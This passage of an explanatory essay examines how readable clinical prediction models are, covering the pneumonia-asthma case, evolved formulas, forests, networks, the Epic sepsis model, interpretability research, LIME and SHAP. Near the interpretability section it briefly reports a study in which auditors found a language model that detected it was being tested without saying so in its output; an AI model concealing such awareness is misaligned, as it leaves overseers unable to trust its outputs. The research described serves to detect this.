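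Which predictions count as errors depends on the labels. Cava Lab's *Interpreting a glass-box clinical prediction model of resistant hypertension* (2023) describes how clinicians on the team reviewed patients' charts and the team treated their verdicts as the truth. The formula therefore predicts what these reviewers would decide. The item on mentions of hypertension may work partly because the reviewers read the same notes.

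### Pneumonia and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes in detail the real project behind Lipton's example of asthma and pneumonia. In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

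One of the other methods was less accurate but learned simple rules that people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a talk at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the researchers asked the doctors about this rule at the next project meeting, and the doctors said the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, so hospitals admitted these patients immediately, often straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) later added that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

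The rule described the data correctly but would have been dangerous to use in deciding whom to admit. The researchers assumed that the neural networks, trained on the same patients, had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected for it by removing asthma as an input, leaving out patients with asthma, or changing those patients' recorded outcomes. They rejected the networks anyway because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. For example, if doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia more aggressively, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers instead chose readable models such as logistic regression. The logistic model had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the asthma coefficient and set it to zero or make it positive.

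Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom about 11% had died. They used a generalized additive model with some pairs of inputs:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

Each f is a curve for a single input or a coloured map for a pair. The training procedure learns its shape from the data, so nobody has to assume that risk rises in a straight line with age. The model had 56 terms, 46 for single inputs and 10 for pairs. Readers could inspect it in a similar way to an evolved formula, though it wasn't one, because it adds up separate parts.

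Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. Researchers on the original project had missed the lung disease and chest pain patterns, even though they had used readable models. Readers probably caught the asthma rule because it contradicted what doctors knew, and a wrong pattern that sounds reasonable is much harder to notice.

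The graphs also exposed problems in the records. The curve for heart rate was high at both ends and flat from 40 to 120, because no patient in the data had a recorded rate in that range. Staff had apparently treated all those rates as normal, and the database stored them as 0, the value recorded for 91% of patients. If a hospital entered a true rate of 80, the model would have no data to base its prediction on. Caruana and colleagues found this by looking at the curve alongside the data. A clinician reading a short formula could not have detected the problem from the term "heart rate" alone.

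Clinicians could repair the asthma term by removing it or by redrawing its graph so that asthma raised the risk. Removing one term from an additive model doesn't change the others. Many evolved formulas are harder to edit, because an input may sit inside a fraction or determine which branch applies. FEAT's formula is additive at the top level, so a clinician could delete the calcium item without changing the rest. Even in an additive model, the data can't show how much risk to assign to asthma after the repair, since no hospital would withhold treatment from these patients to find out. The repaired model might also look less accurate on test data, because patients with asthma died less often there too.

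Short formulas may avoid the asthma problem without solving it. A search limited to six inputs might leave out asthma because too few patients have it to justify using an input for it. The formula would then look sensible but predict the same risk for a patient with asthma as for an otherwise identical patient without it, although the doctors considered patients with asthma to be at much higher risk.

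### Reading coefficients as causes

Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the original pneumonia model, including its asthma term, is correct for a health insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under usual care. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient wants to know what would happen without that care. A clinician can't judge whether a coefficient is right from the model alone, because that depends on how the model will be used.

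The largest coefficient in FEAT's formula is for visits while on three or more drugs, which multiply the predicted odds of resistant hypertension by 3.8. If a doctor had prescribed only two drugs, the prediction would have been lower, but the patient's blood pressure would probably have been higher. Because the item identifies patients by the treatment they receive, it is useful for deciding whom to test for a hormone disorder but not for deciding whether to add a drug.

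Thresholds can reflect human behaviour too. Caruana warns that jumps in risk at round numbers almost always come from human habits or policies. If doctors treat patients differently above a systolic pressure of 130, a model may find a threshold near 130 even if nothing changes biologically at that pressure. An evolved threshold that matches a guideline is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because the guideline may have shaped the data.

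A single term can also have more than one medical meaning. Wilstrup and Cave offer two readings of 1/E. The first is that a given loss of pumping ability matters more when the heart is already weak. A drop in E from 0.30 to 0.29 raises 1/E by 0.115, about four times as much as a drop from 0.60 to 0.59. The second is that 1/E might measure how long blood stays in the heart. If the heart pumps out a fraction E of its blood with each beat, blood stays in the chamber for an average of 1/E beats, or 3.3 beats when E is 0.30. Both readings fit the same numbers, so choosing between them would require other evidence, such as measurements of blood flow. Ferguson and colleagues therefore recommend symbolic regression for prediction and for exploring data, but not for confirming a hypothesis.

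### Two formulas from Brush

Aldeia and colleagues trained Brush to reproduce the high-risk warnings of two existing scores. Its example formulas are a good test of what reading can achieve, because a reader can compare each one with the original score. For each score, they chose the smallest formula from preliminary runs that had an AUPRC and a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of high-risk and low-risk patients classified correctly) of at least 0.9.

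The first formula imitates the Cardiac Arrest Risk Triage score, or CART, which gives points for breathing rate, heart rate, diastolic pressure and age. A total of 12 or more means high risk. As code, the formula is about two dozen lines of nested if-then rules. It first classifies anyone who breathes 21 or more times a minute as high risk. This step only partly matches CART, although Aldeia and colleagues describe it as consistent with the original score. CART gives 12 points for 24 breaths a minute, which is enough on its own, but only 8 points for 21 to 23. A 40-year-old who breathes 22 times a minute and has otherwise normal readings therefore scores only 8, but the formula classifies them as high risk. If the patient is 55 or over, CART adds at least 4 points for age, so the classification is correct. The formula had a balanced accuracy of 0.99 despite this mistake, presumably because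 it affects few patients.

Further down, for some patients who are not above about 70, the formula calculates age minus heart rate. Subtracting beats per minute from years makes no sense as a measurement, and it also lowers the predicted risk as heart rate rises, whereas in CART a faster heart rate can only add points. Suppose two 69-year-olds reach this branch and differ only in heart rate, one at 60 and the other at 100. CART gives both the same total. The formula gives the first a log-odds of 9, which is near certainty of high risk, and the second −31, which is practically no chance of high risk.

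The last branch, for patients who meet none of the earlier conditions, is −189.94 divided by oxygen saturation. CART doesn't use oxygen saturation, so it played no part in the warnings Brush was trying to reproduce. At a saturation of 98%, the branch gives a log-odds of −1.94, or a probability of 13%. At 80%, which is dangerously low, it gives −2.37, or 9%, so the predicted risk falls slightly as the patient gets worse. In practice the term acts as a constant meaning "not high risk", and replacing it with −2 would change no classification at a threshold of 50%. Aldeia and colleagues acknowledge that the term may be an artefact and could be simplified.

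The second formula, which imitates the simplified MEWS, looks much better than the first but is wrong for some patients. Brush found the relevant inputs among 77 candidates and recovered some of the score's exact thresholds: a heart rate of 111, a systolic pressure of 200 and a temperature of 38.5. If a patient reaches any one of these, the formula gives a fixed value that makes high risk virtually certain. But each adds only 2 points in MEWS, and high risk requires 3. The third point usually comes from breathing, since 15 to 20 breaths a minute adds 1 point and many patients are in that range. The formula's shortcut therefore works as long as patients breathe at the usual rate. A patient with a heart rate of 115, 14 breaths a minute and normal pressure and temperature has a MEWS of 2, and the formula wrongly raises a warning. The formula also includes the number of hospital admissions in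 the past year, which MEWS doesn't use.

The visible oxygen term is an advantage if someone checks the formula before a hospital uses it, because they can work out what the term does and remove it. In a random forest, oxygen saturation could do the same harm without anyone noticing. But the term's presence also suggests that the search will add meaningless terms if they fit the data, and a clinician who trusted the formula because it was readable might assume that it treats low oxygen as a danger.

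The oxygen and calcium terms also look alike on the page, since each is an unexpected measurement in a formula that otherwise makes sense. Researchers found by calculation that the oxygen term was a disguised constant, but they had to return to the patient data to find that the calcium term was a plausible clue about drugs and glands. The Brush formulas were unusually easy to check because researchers could compare them with the original scores, whereas a formula that predicts deaths has no original score to compare it with.

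Some terms in an evolved formula have almost no effect on its prediction. Deng and colleagues published an example formula for intensive care patients that contains a threshold for creatinine, but the arithmetic around the threshold makes its contribution negligible. A reader would naturally but wrongly conclude that the predicted risk changes when creatinine passes that level. Deng and colleagues noted the negligible contribution themselves and left the threshold out of the simplified version they printed.

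### Different runs, different formulas

A clinician usually sees one formula, but a different random start could have produced another, which is one reason La Cava and colleagues ran FEAT ten times. Ferguson and colleagues note that small changes in the training data can also lead to very different formulas. They connect this to the Rashomon effect, the observation that many different models often predict a dataset almost equally well.

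Sometimes two formulas only look different, like the two ways of writing mean arterial pressure in the previous section. Most people can confirm with a little algebra that those two are equal, but Ferguson and colleagues give a pair, one with cosines and one with square roots, that few clinicians would recognise as equal.

Real differences between formulas affect the explanations patients receive. Suppose one run's formula uses calcium, another's uses days on diuretics, and both flag the same patients. The reasons a hospital gives a patient would then depend on a random number. If the two formulas flag different patients, some patients' results depend on chance as well. A clinician who reads only one of the formulas would not see either problem.

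One remedy is to repeat the search many times and count which inputs and combinations of inputs keep appearing, as Rosseti, Caravaggio and colleagues (2026) did in *A study on healthcare expenditure in Italian regions via Symbolic Regression*. They studied regional spending, but the method would also work for patient data. They stated that their formulas were for exploring patterns and could not estimate the effect of changing an input. Counting can also understate the importance of inputs that closely resemble each other. If half the runs use the average number of visits and the other half use the median, neither looks essential, even though every formula relies on the same information.

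A large supply of formulas also makes it easier to find one that looks right. Deng and colleagues had 100 candidates for each dataset, ten from each of ten random starts, and chose their examples for clinical interpretability as well as accuracy. The chosen formulas had between zero and six working thresholds. Selecting for interpretability is a reasonable way to find a formula for doctors to use, but it weakens the argument that the formula must be sound because it makes medical sense, since at least one of 100 candidates was likely to make sense. La Cava and colleagues selected their formula by accuracy and size alone, so its resemblance to the clinicians' own rule is better evidence that it is sound.

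### What size leaves out

FEAT's formula has a size of 11, but this counts each input as one part, however much work went into producing it. "Visits while on three or more drugs" requires a list of blood pressure drugs, a definition of a visit, and a way to tell from prescription dates which drugs a patient was on that day. A team with expert knowledge built this input before FEAT began its search. To count mentions of hypertension, software has to search the clinical notes, and a reader can't tell from the formula whether "no history of hypertension" counts as a mention. In principle, one input could be the output of a random forest with 100,000 parts, and the formula's size would still be 11.

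La Cava and colleagues consider small size necessary but not sufficient for interpretability, and they accept that FEAT's formulas may be less intuitive than rules written by experts. Brush's expression "age minus heart rate" supports their view, because it has only three parts but is harder to justify than the whole MEWS table.

A model may not need to be small for a clinician to check it. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model had 56 terms, and readers still found the problems with asthma, lung disease and chest pain because they could look at one graph at a time. The same researchers also trained a model with 4,456 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. That is too many to read, so they sorted the terms by how much each contributed to a patient's risk. For one patient with a 93% predicted risk, the top four terms all counted earlier hospital stays, including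 19 in the past year. For another, the top six were drugs, mostly for cancer and the side effects of its treatment, and together they multiplied the odds by about 4.7. A doctor could understand these predictions quite well. But sorting works for only one patient at a time, and a harmful pattern like the one for asthma could go unnoticed among thousands of terms until it affected someone.

How readable a formula is also depends on the reader. Aldeia and colleagues write that purely mathematical formulas can be a drawback in health care because they require mathematical literacy, and that people often prefer decision trees when they need an interpretable model. Caruana and colleagues used graphs even for yes-or-no inputs such as asthma, partly because some users are less comfortable with numbers. A nurse may not understand a logarithm of the breathing rate, like the one in Brush's second formula,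 even though a statistician would find it simple. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues argue that many accurate models never reach routine use because staff can't remember them or apply them at the bedside, so AgentScore produces checklists with one point per item. These checklists lack the finer weights of a formula like FEAT's, in which visits on three drugs count for more than three times as much as high calcium.

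Ferguson and colleagues add that a simple equation can behave in complicated ways and mislead its users, who may trust it more than they should. Clinicians could easily trust Brush's first formula too much. Its opening rule about fast breathing is short and medically sensible, so a busy clinician might well accept it without looking up how many points CART gives for 22 breaths a minute.

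## Why can random forests, boosted trees and deep networks not be read the same way?

Each step in a random forest, a boosted-tree model or a deep network is simple enough to do by hand. The models are hard to read because of how many steps there are and how they combine. The three examples below show this with tiny versions of the models and invented numbers. Each estimates the risk that the patient from the MEWS example, aged 60, with a systolic pressure of 96, a heart rate of 104 and 22 breaths a minute, will deteriorate within a day.

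### Averaging three trees

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. The computer grows each tree from a different random sample of patients and restricts it to random selections of the inputs, so the trees differ.

| Tree | Rule | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 21 breaths a minute: 3%. Otherwise, 30% if systolic pressure is below 100 and 12% if not. | 30% |
| 2 | Heart rate of 110 or more: 25%. Otherwise, 10% if aged 70 or over and 4% if not. | 4% |
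| 3 | Systolic pressure below 90: 40%. Otherwise, 20% at 25 or more breaths a minute and 5% if fewer. | 5% |

The forest's estimate is the average, 13%. If the patient's blood pressure rose to 105, tree 1 would give 12% and the average would drop to 7%. For a patient who breathes 14 times a minute, the same rise would not change the estimate, because tree 1 uses blood pressure only when breathing is fast. The forest therefore has no single number for the effect of blood pressure, whereas the Mayo equation has one for the effect of a spiky edge. In a forest with hundreds of trees, the effect of one input can depend on dozens of others.

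The patient's path through a single tree explains its result, but no one path explains a forest's result, because the forest averages its trees. Suppose a hospital flags patients whose predicted risk is 12% or more. Tree 1 contributes 10 percentage points to this patient's average, which isn't enough, so the flag also depends on the other two trees, even though both put the patient at low risk. Fast breathing and low blood pressure guarantee a flag, but a reader can confirm this only by working out the lowest values the other two trees could give.

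Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations*, give an example in which the reason is even more scattered. Three trees vote on whether a plant is a Cattleya orchid, using four features. For a plant that has all four, fragrant flowers and sympodial growth (spreading sideways through new shoots) are enough for a majority of yes votes, whatever the values of the other two features. But which trees form that majority depends on those other two features, so no fixed pair of trees contains the reason.

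### Adding trees that correct each other

A boosted model adds up the outputs of its trees, each trained on the errors left by the trees before it. Suppose the model starts from a log-odds of −3.0, a risk of about 5%. The first tree adds 1.5 for patients who take 21 or more breaths a minute and subtracts 0.4 for everyone else. A patient breathing that fast is now at −1.5, a risk of about 18%.

Among fast breathers, that estimate is too low for patients with a pressure below 100 and too high for the rest. The second tree therefore adds 0.4 for the first group, subtracts 0.6 for the second and makes no change for slow breathers. The patient's final estimate is −1.1, or 25%.

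Together, the two trees raise the log-odds for a patient with fast breathing and normal pressure by 0.9, but someone who read only the second tree would conclude that this combination lowers the risk. The second tree makes sense only as a correction to the first, and in a model with 500 trees, the last tree is a correction to the other 499.

### Two inputs through a small network

A network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum and then applies a simple function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Let r be the breathing rate and p the systolic pressure, both on the standardised scale from the section on evolving formulas. This patient has r = 1.5 and p = −1. A network with two hidden units (units between the inputs and the output) might be:

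h₁ = max(0, r − 0.8p − 0.5)

h₂ = max(0, 0.6r + 0.9p + 0.2)

log-odds = −2.5 + 0.8h₁ − 0.5h₂

For this patient, h₁ is 1.8 and h₂ is 0.2. The log-odds is −2.5 + 1.44 − 0.10 = −1.16, a risk of 24%.

The first unit is high when breathing is fast and pressure is low, which a doctor might recognise as a sign of shock. The second is high when breathing is fast and pressure is high. It lowers the predicted risk and has no obvious clinical meaning. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors and does not require a unit to match a medical concept.

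While both units are above zero, the network equals a plain formula, −3.0 + 0.5r − 1.09p. If the patient's pressure falls to p = −1.3, the second unit drops to zero and the formula becomes −2.9 + 0.8r − 0.64p, which gives breathing more weight and pressure less. Two units can produce at most four such formulas, few enough for a person to write down. A hundred units have about 10³⁰ on-off combinations, although many may never occur. In a deep network, later units take their inputs from earlier units instead of from the patient's record, so a reader has to interpret the earlier units first.

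### From three trees to 119,760 parts

The table lists La Cava and colleagues' full-scale models for treatment-resistant high blood pressure. The last column gives the time needed to read each model at one part per second.

| Model | Size | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved formula (FEAT) | 11 | 11 seconds |
| Decision tree | 67 | 1 minute |
| Logistic model trained to drop weak inputs | 130 | 2 minutes |
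| Logistic model that keeps all inputs | 331 | 5½ minutes |
| Random forest | 119,760 | 33 hours |

The formula was also much smaller than the forest for the two other conditions La Cava and colleagues studied. For ordinary hypertension, the formula had a size of 18 and the forest 67,276. For hypertension with unexplained low potassium, the formula had a size of 8 and the forest 16,256.

Checking the prediction for one patient takes less time than reading the whole forest, because the patient follows only one path through each tree. In a forest of 100 trees with ten questions per path, a reader could answer all 1,000 questions in an afternoon. The reader would then have 100 numbers to average and a list of 1,000 conditions that the patient meets. They could confirm the arithmetic but would be little closer to knowing which conditions mattered.

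### Simple questions with slow answers

A computer can read 119,760 parts in an instant, but finding the reason for a prediction may still be hard. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proposed calling one kind of model more interpretable than another if a computer can answer questions about its predictions more easily. One such question is which inputs form a sufficient reason, meaning that the prediction stays the same whatever values the other inputs take. In the three-tree forest, breathing rate and pressure are the smallest sufficient reason for the flag. Another question is how few inputs would have to change to reverse the prediction. For the same patient the answer is one, because slower breathing would be enough.

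The table combines their results with those for ensembles that Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) proved or collected in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*. All of them concern yes-or-no predictions, and for simplicity the inputs are also yes-or-no.

| Question about one prediction | Linear model | One tree | Many trees | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do these inputs fix the result? | fast | fast | hard | hard |
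| How few inputs must change to reverse it? | fast | fast | hard | hard |
| What is the smallest set that fixes it? | fast | hard | harder | harder |
| How many possible patients with these values would get a yes? | hardest | fast | hardest | hardest |

"Fast" means that the time needed grows moderately with model size. "Hard" means that a fast method for every case would also solve the large class of problems mentioned under symbolic regression, for which nobody has found a fast method. "Harder" means that a computer would probably still be slow even if it could answer any "hard" question in one step. Researchers believe that the counting problems marked "hardest" are more difficult still.

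In a linear model, the smallest set of inputs that fixes the result is easy to find because each input changes the total by a fixed amount. For example, a checklist might give 3, 2 and 1 points for three findings and flag totals of 4 or more. If a patient has all three, the two largest add up to 5, so the patient is flagged whatever the third is. The computer only has to rank the inputs by points and add them in order until the result can't change.

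With one tree, a computer can check whether a set of inputs fixes the result by following every branch consistent with those inputs and seeing whether they all end the same way. With many trees, it may have to consider combinations of endings. Three trees with 8 endings each have 512 combinations, while 100 such trees have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. This is why Bassan and Amir's team found that making the trees smaller doesn't remove the difficulty, whereas limiting their number makes most of the questions manageable. They recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanation matters. That advice suits software, but a person may well find a deep tree harder to read than a shallow one. The team also showed that this check is already hard for a vote between only two linear models.

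These results broadly, but not perfectly, match the common view that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than networks. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for a single decision tree, the standard example of a readable model. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) describes an easier goal, a sufficient reason from which nothing can be removed. The computer starts with all the inputs and drops each one that turns out to be unnecessary, but the result may not be the smallest sufficient reason. For the orchid, this procedure could end with the number of leaves, large flowers and sympodial growth, even though a sufficient reason with only two features exists.

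In the last row of the table, counting is fast for a tree but very hard for a linear model. Barceló and colleagues found that this difficulty disappears if the weights are small whole numbers, as they are in a bedside score. They also found some evidence that depth matters in networks. Under an unproved assumption from complexity theory, finding the smallest change is harder for certain networks with 36 layers than for those with 6.

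"Hard" describes the worst cases, and a particular hospital's forest may be much easier to explain. Audemard and colleagues cite experiments in which software found sufficient reasons for random forests quite efficiently, although the problem is hard in theory. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025), which analyzes how hard such questions are for models ranging from single trees to ensembles, also urges caution about drawing immediate practical conclusions. Barceló and colleagues do not present their measure as the right definition of interpretability, because most definitions depend on what people understand. For example, a computer could find the smallest sufficient reason in a second, but a doctor could still be unable to interpret the 40 laboratory values it contains.

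Explaining a model's behaviour over a group of patients can be easier than explaining its prediction for one of them. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) looked for sets of inputs that keep predictions unchanged with a chosen probability, such as 95%, on average across a fixed dataset. They proved that a computer can quickly find such a set from which no input can be removed without losing this property, even for a network or a forest. The same task remains hard for a single patient. A hospital could therefore learn which inputs its model relies on in general and still be unable to tell which ones decided a particular patient's prediction.

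### Is "cannot" the right word?

This is consistent with Lipton's point that a model's size matters more than its family. The three-tree forest and the two-unit network are readable, but nobody could keep the 331-coefficient logistic model in mind, although it belongs to the same family as the Mayo equation. Evolved formulas can be large too, and symbolic regression produces short ones because researchers constrain their size. PS-Tree, a program that evolves a separate formula for each branch of a decision tree, produces models that Aldeia and colleagues describe as overly large. They capped Brush's formulas at 128 parts in their benchmark tests.

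The number of inputs explains much of the difference. FEAT's formula has six inputs, so there are only 64 sets to consider when looking for the smallest sufficient reason. Any type of model with 331 inputs has about 4 × 10⁹⁹ sets.

If every tree in a boosted model uses only one input, the trees for each input, such as breathing rate, add up to a single curve. Thousands of trees then reduce to one graph per input, which a clinician can inspect as readers inspected Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model. The model in the boosting example can't be reduced this way because its second tree combines breathing rate with pressure.

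Making a model small doesn't help much if its parts have no meaning. The two-unit network has only nine numbers, but its second unit is as hard to justify as Brush's "age minus heart rate".

The forests that La Cava and colleagues trained cannot be read the same way, and neither can deep networks of the usual size. But this is not true of every model of these types, because whether a model can be read depends on its size and on what its parts mean.

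### A simple model that outsiders couldn't read

Epic Systems, an American company that sells medical records software, released a model in 2018 to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes this first version as a proprietary penalised logistic regression, the same kind of model as the larger logistic models in the hypertension study. It could have been published as a list of coefficients, so it was opaque to outsiders mainly because the company owned it.

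Independent researchers could still test the model by comparing its scores with patients' outcomes. Several external validations, including a prominent one in 2021, found that it ranked patients poorly and estimated their risk inaccurately. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROCs in such studies ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

Wong and colleagues suggest that one cause may have been the use of antibiotics as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so an alert based on that order can arrive too late to be useful. A doctor who saw an antibiotic term in a published equation could have raised this objection before any hospital used the model. However, finding the model's AUROC still required testing.

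Epic released a second version in 2022 that uses boosted trees. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for the new version and between 0.65 and 0.84 for the old one. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were correct, against 7% to 14% for the old version. The less readable model was better at every site, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trees, because Epic also addressed earlier problems in the method and each site tuned the new version to local records.

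Epic has also become somewhat more open. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, report that the company's customers can get full details of how it developed the second version. Their health system in Massachusetts trained its copy on about 250,000 local visits. But each hospital that trains its own copy ends up with a different model, so no single description covers them all. The same score can also mean different things at different hospitals. In Wong and colleagues' study, the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. At those thresholds, a score of 20 would have set off an alert only at Michigan.

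Publishing the first version would have made it about as readable as any long logistic model. Publishing the second would let outsiders run it, test it and search it for suspicious inputs, but they probably still couldn't follow the whole calculation. Epic told Wong and colleagues that, as of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second.

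### Looking inside deep networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the units of a trained network do. An early obstacle was that many units seemed to have several unrelated functions. In one image network, the same unit responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this picture is too pessimistic. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of networks, and presents this as a working hypothesis. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the unit responses examined had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of units interpretable. The new figures depend on where the researcher sets the threshold for a weak response and on what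 counts as one job.

Researchers have also isolated small groups of connected units that carry out a particular task. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* reports that in networks with deliberately sparse connections, researchers can often understand such a group completely with a day's work. Units picked at random from the same networks are much less clear.

Two leading teams have nevertheless moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their group at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at the AI company Anthropic. That team had mainly aimed to break networks into understandable components and describe how these work together, but it now favours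 research that can help with safety immediately or within about 6 to 18 months. Lindsey attributes the change partly to concern that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the output may miss problems.

One of the newer methods translates a network's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a list of internal numbers in words and another to recover the numbers from the description. More accurate recovery requires a description that contains more information about the numbers. The descriptions helped auditors find cases in which a model had detected that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers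 checked their examples by other methods.

These findings all come from image and language models and may not hold for a network that predicts sepsis from laboratory results. Even if they do, knowing what each unit responds to would make the network decomposable in Lipton's sense but not simulatable, because a doctor with a clear label for each of 10,000 units would still have to follow how they combine for one patient.

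## Can an explanation added afterwards make up for opacity?

A hospital that uses a random forest or a deep network can add a second program to explain the model's predictions. Some of these post-hoc methods approximate the whole model with a simpler one. Others explain the prediction for one patient at a time, by listing the inputs that mattered most or colouring the important parts of a scan. The model still makes its predictions by the original calculation, so the value of an explanation depends on how closely it matches that calculation and on what the doctor wants to know.

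### Formulas that imitate a model

A surrogate is a readable model, such as a small tree, a linear model or an evolved formula, that researchers train to reproduce an opaque model's predictions. As Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) explain in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, researchers fit it to those predictions and not to what happened to the patients. To evolve a formula, a researcher could run a random forest on a few thousand patient records, record the risk it predicts for each patient, and use symbolic regression to find a short formula that matches those risks.

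A surrogate formula can match a network exactly for some patients and be wrong for others, and a reader cannot tell which from the formula alone. In the two-unit network from the previous section, the log-odds equal −3.0 + 0.5r − 1.09p while both units are above zero, where r is the breathing rate and p the systolic pressure, both on the standardised scale. Suppose a researcher used this formula as a surrogate for the network for all patients. For the patient in that example (r = 1.5, p = −1), both give 24%. If the pressure fell to p = −2, the network would give 40% and the formula 48%. For a patient with slow breathing and average pressure (r = −1, p = 0), the network gives 8% and the formula 3%.

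A surrogate can also match a model's predictions but calculate them differently, as with the oxygen term in Brush's imitation of the CART score. Rudin gives another example from criminal justice. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both in the data, a surrogate could match the predictions fairly well with a rule about race. A judge who read that rule would believe the model had rated someone as high risk because they were black, even though the model did not use race.

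If a surrogate predicts patients' outcomes as well as the opaque model does, the hospital can use the surrogate instead. The usual reason to keep the opaque model is that it is more accurate. But any difference in accuracy comes from patients for whom the two models' predictions differ, and for those patients the surrogate describes the opaque model wrongly. The surrogate's explanation is therefore least reliable for the patients who justify keeping the opaque model.

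### LIME

It is easier to imitate a model for patients similar to one person than for everyone. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method for this called LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of a patient's record and runs the opaque model on each. It then looks for a simple linear model g that makes this sum as small as possible:

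Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is an altered copy, f(z) is the opaque model's prediction for it, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the patient. A limit on the number of inputs keeps g short. In one illustration, an opaque model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can compare this list with what they know about flu.

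Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on logistic models and decision trees that used at most ten words to judge whether a product review was positive. These models were readable, so the team could check LIME's explanations against the words the models actually used. LIME found more than 90% of them. The team acknowledged that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model, and warned that a linear explanation may fail if the model's behaviour is far from linear even among cases similar to the patient's.

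### SHAP values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed dividing each prediction among the inputs by a rule from game theory. The calculation starts from a baseline prediction, made as if nothing were known about the patient. It then adds the patient's inputs one at a time and records how much each changes the prediction. The order can matter, so the SHAP value of an input is its average change over all possible orders:

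φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out input i. Here n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and f(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only this rule meets three conditions. The values and the baseline must add up to the model's prediction, and an absent input must get a value of zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, regardless of the other inputs, that input's value must not fall.

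Even so, SHAP values can leave out what a doctor most wants to know. Consider two models that each use two risk factors:

| Patient | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither factor (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| One factor | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both factors | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a patient has both factors. In model A, the factor added first changes nothing, and the one added second raises the predicted risk from 0 to 1. Each factor comes first in one of the two orders, so its SHAP value is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. In model B, each factor adds 0.5 in either order, so its SHAP value is also 0.5. The explanations are identical, but removing one factor would lower the predicted risk to 0 in model A and only to 0.5 in model B.

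Whether LIME distinguishes the two models depends on its settings. If it uses all four combinations of the factors and halves a copy's weight for each factor changed, it gives each factor 0.67 in model A and 0.5 in model B. With equal weights, it gives each factor 0.5 in both models. As the weights fall more steeply, the figure for model A approaches 1, the effect of removing one factor from this patient. The user chooses how steeply the weights fall, and no single choice is correct.

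The same thing happens in the three-tree forest from the previous section. It gave a risk of 13% to a patient with 22 breaths a minute and a systolic pressure of 96. An otherwise identical patient with 14 breaths a minute and a pressure of 120 would get 4%. With the second patient as the baseline, SHAP attributes 6 of the 9 percentage points to breathing and 3 to pressure. But changing only the breathing rate to 14 would lower the estimate by 9 points, and changing only the pressure to 120 would lower it by 6. A doctor who read the SHAP values as the benefit of correcting each problem would underestimate both.

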